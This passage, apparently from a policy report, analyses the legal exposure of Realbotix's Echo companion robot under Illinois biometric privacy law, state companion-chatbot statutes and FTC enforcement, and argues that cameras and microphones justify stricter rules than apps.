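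Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, covers voiceprints and any "scan of hand or face geometry". Before a company collects a scan, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release, which can be signed electronically. A company that holds scans must also publish a schedule for deleting them. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is intentional or reckless. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they don't need to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method have counted as one violation for damages.

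Realbotix's best defence would be its promise to keep face data on the robot or a paired device. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court dismissed a claim about the face and fingerprint scans that unlock iPhones. The users had chosen to store the scans on their own phones and could delete them, so Apple neither possessed nor collected them. An Echo owner who saves their own face on their own robot is in much the same position.

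The neighbour isn't, because she chose nothing and can't delete anything. In *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), a federal court let a claim proceed alleging that Apple's Photos app automatically created face data on people's devices and gave them no way to turn this off. If Echo scans everyone by default, her lawyers would cite that case. The defence would be even weaker if the data reached Realbotix's servers, for instance to keep a digital twin up to date.

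What the robot does after the comparison also matters. *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) involved a man who didn't use Facebook but appeared in photographs his friends had uploaded. Facebook's software measured his face to see whether it matched a user's. A federal appeals court in California held that the Illinois law didn't cover those measurements, because they couldn't identify him. By that reasoning, which doesn't bind Illinois courts, an Echo that checks the neighbour's face and discards the result may be within the law. An Echo that saves her face under her name, so that it can greet her next week, is much harder to defend. Realbotix has advertised the second ability, saying Vinci can link returning visitors to earlier conversations.

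Storing the data locally could also shift legal responsibility to the owner. The Illinois law applies to any "private entity," which includes individuals, and it has no general exemption for households. If Realbotix doesn't possess the neighbour's scan because the owner controls it, the neighbour could argue that the owner possesses it. The neighbour is unlikely to sue over a social visit, and no court appears to have applied the law to a robot's owner in this way.

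Sony's robot dog Aibo also recognises faces, and Sony chose not to sell it in Illinois because of this law. Press accounts of the Echo launch mention no such exclusion. Realbotix could instead keep face recognition off in Illinois until each person has signed a release, and owners elsewhere may want the same setting.

### Other states and the federal government

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion laws that 12 states had passed by September 2026. Three were in force and nine take effect in 2027, so most will be new when the first Echo arrives. All 12 require operators to disclose that the companion is an AI and to respond to talk of suicide. Five, including Colorado's, cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction," which clearly includes Echo.

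Several of these laws also forbid a companion from presenting itself as a mental health professional, and states including Illinois, Nevada and Utah have separate laws on AI therapy. This is a problem for Realbotix because, according to GeekWeek, the robot's launch publicity listed therapy among its uses. The company would be safer using only the term "wellness."

The rules may keep changing before delivery. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year. Congress has passed no law on AI companions, but in October 2025 senators proposed the GUARD Act, which would ban them for minors. A December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But as the law firm Nelson Mullins notes, an executive order doesn't override state law as an act of Congress can. Realbotix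 therefore still has to comply with state laws.

The FTC has no specific rule for AI companions. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The FTC was requesting information and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. Realbotix was not among them. The FTC can still act against any company that deceives consumers, which would include Realbotix if it promised to keep face data on the device and then uploaded it.

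A case from the same month is more relevant to robot makers. The FTC accused Apitor, a Chinese maker of toy robots, of letting another company's software collect children's locations through its app without their parents' consent. The FTC held Apitor responsible for what that software did, and Realbotix also depends on other companies' software. The federal law in that case protects any child under 13 whose data an operator knowingly collects.

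### Whether a robot needs stricter rules than an app

California already treats some physical products more strictly than apps. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) gives the text of a ban, lasting until 2031, on toys that contain companion chatbots. The ban applies to products made or marketed "for use in play by children under 16," so it would affect a robot like Moxie but shouldn't affect an $11,950 robot for adults.

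The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* justifies the ban by citing toys that discussed sexually explicit topics in depth. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that a ban is too broad and would deny children technology that might benefit them. Explicit talk is a software fault, and the same model could produce it on a tablet, so this evidence supports better safeguards for both toys and tablets more than it supports a special rule for toys.

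The case for stricter rules on what a robot may say to adults is similarly weak. Mila's digital twin can hold the same conversation on a phone. If the extra rules applied only to the robot, Realbotix could steer customers to the twin. A body might make people more attached to a companion, but no trial has yet compared robots with phone companions closely enough to justify a separate rule.

The case is stronger for cameras and microphones. Someone has to open an app to talk to a chatbot, whereas a robot on a table can see and hear anyone who walks in, including children and people who never accepted its terms. A reasonable extra rule would require a visible light whenever the cameras are on and a guest mode that saves nothing about new people. Both would cost little relative to the robot's price, and Realbotix could add them before the first deliveries without waiting for legislation.
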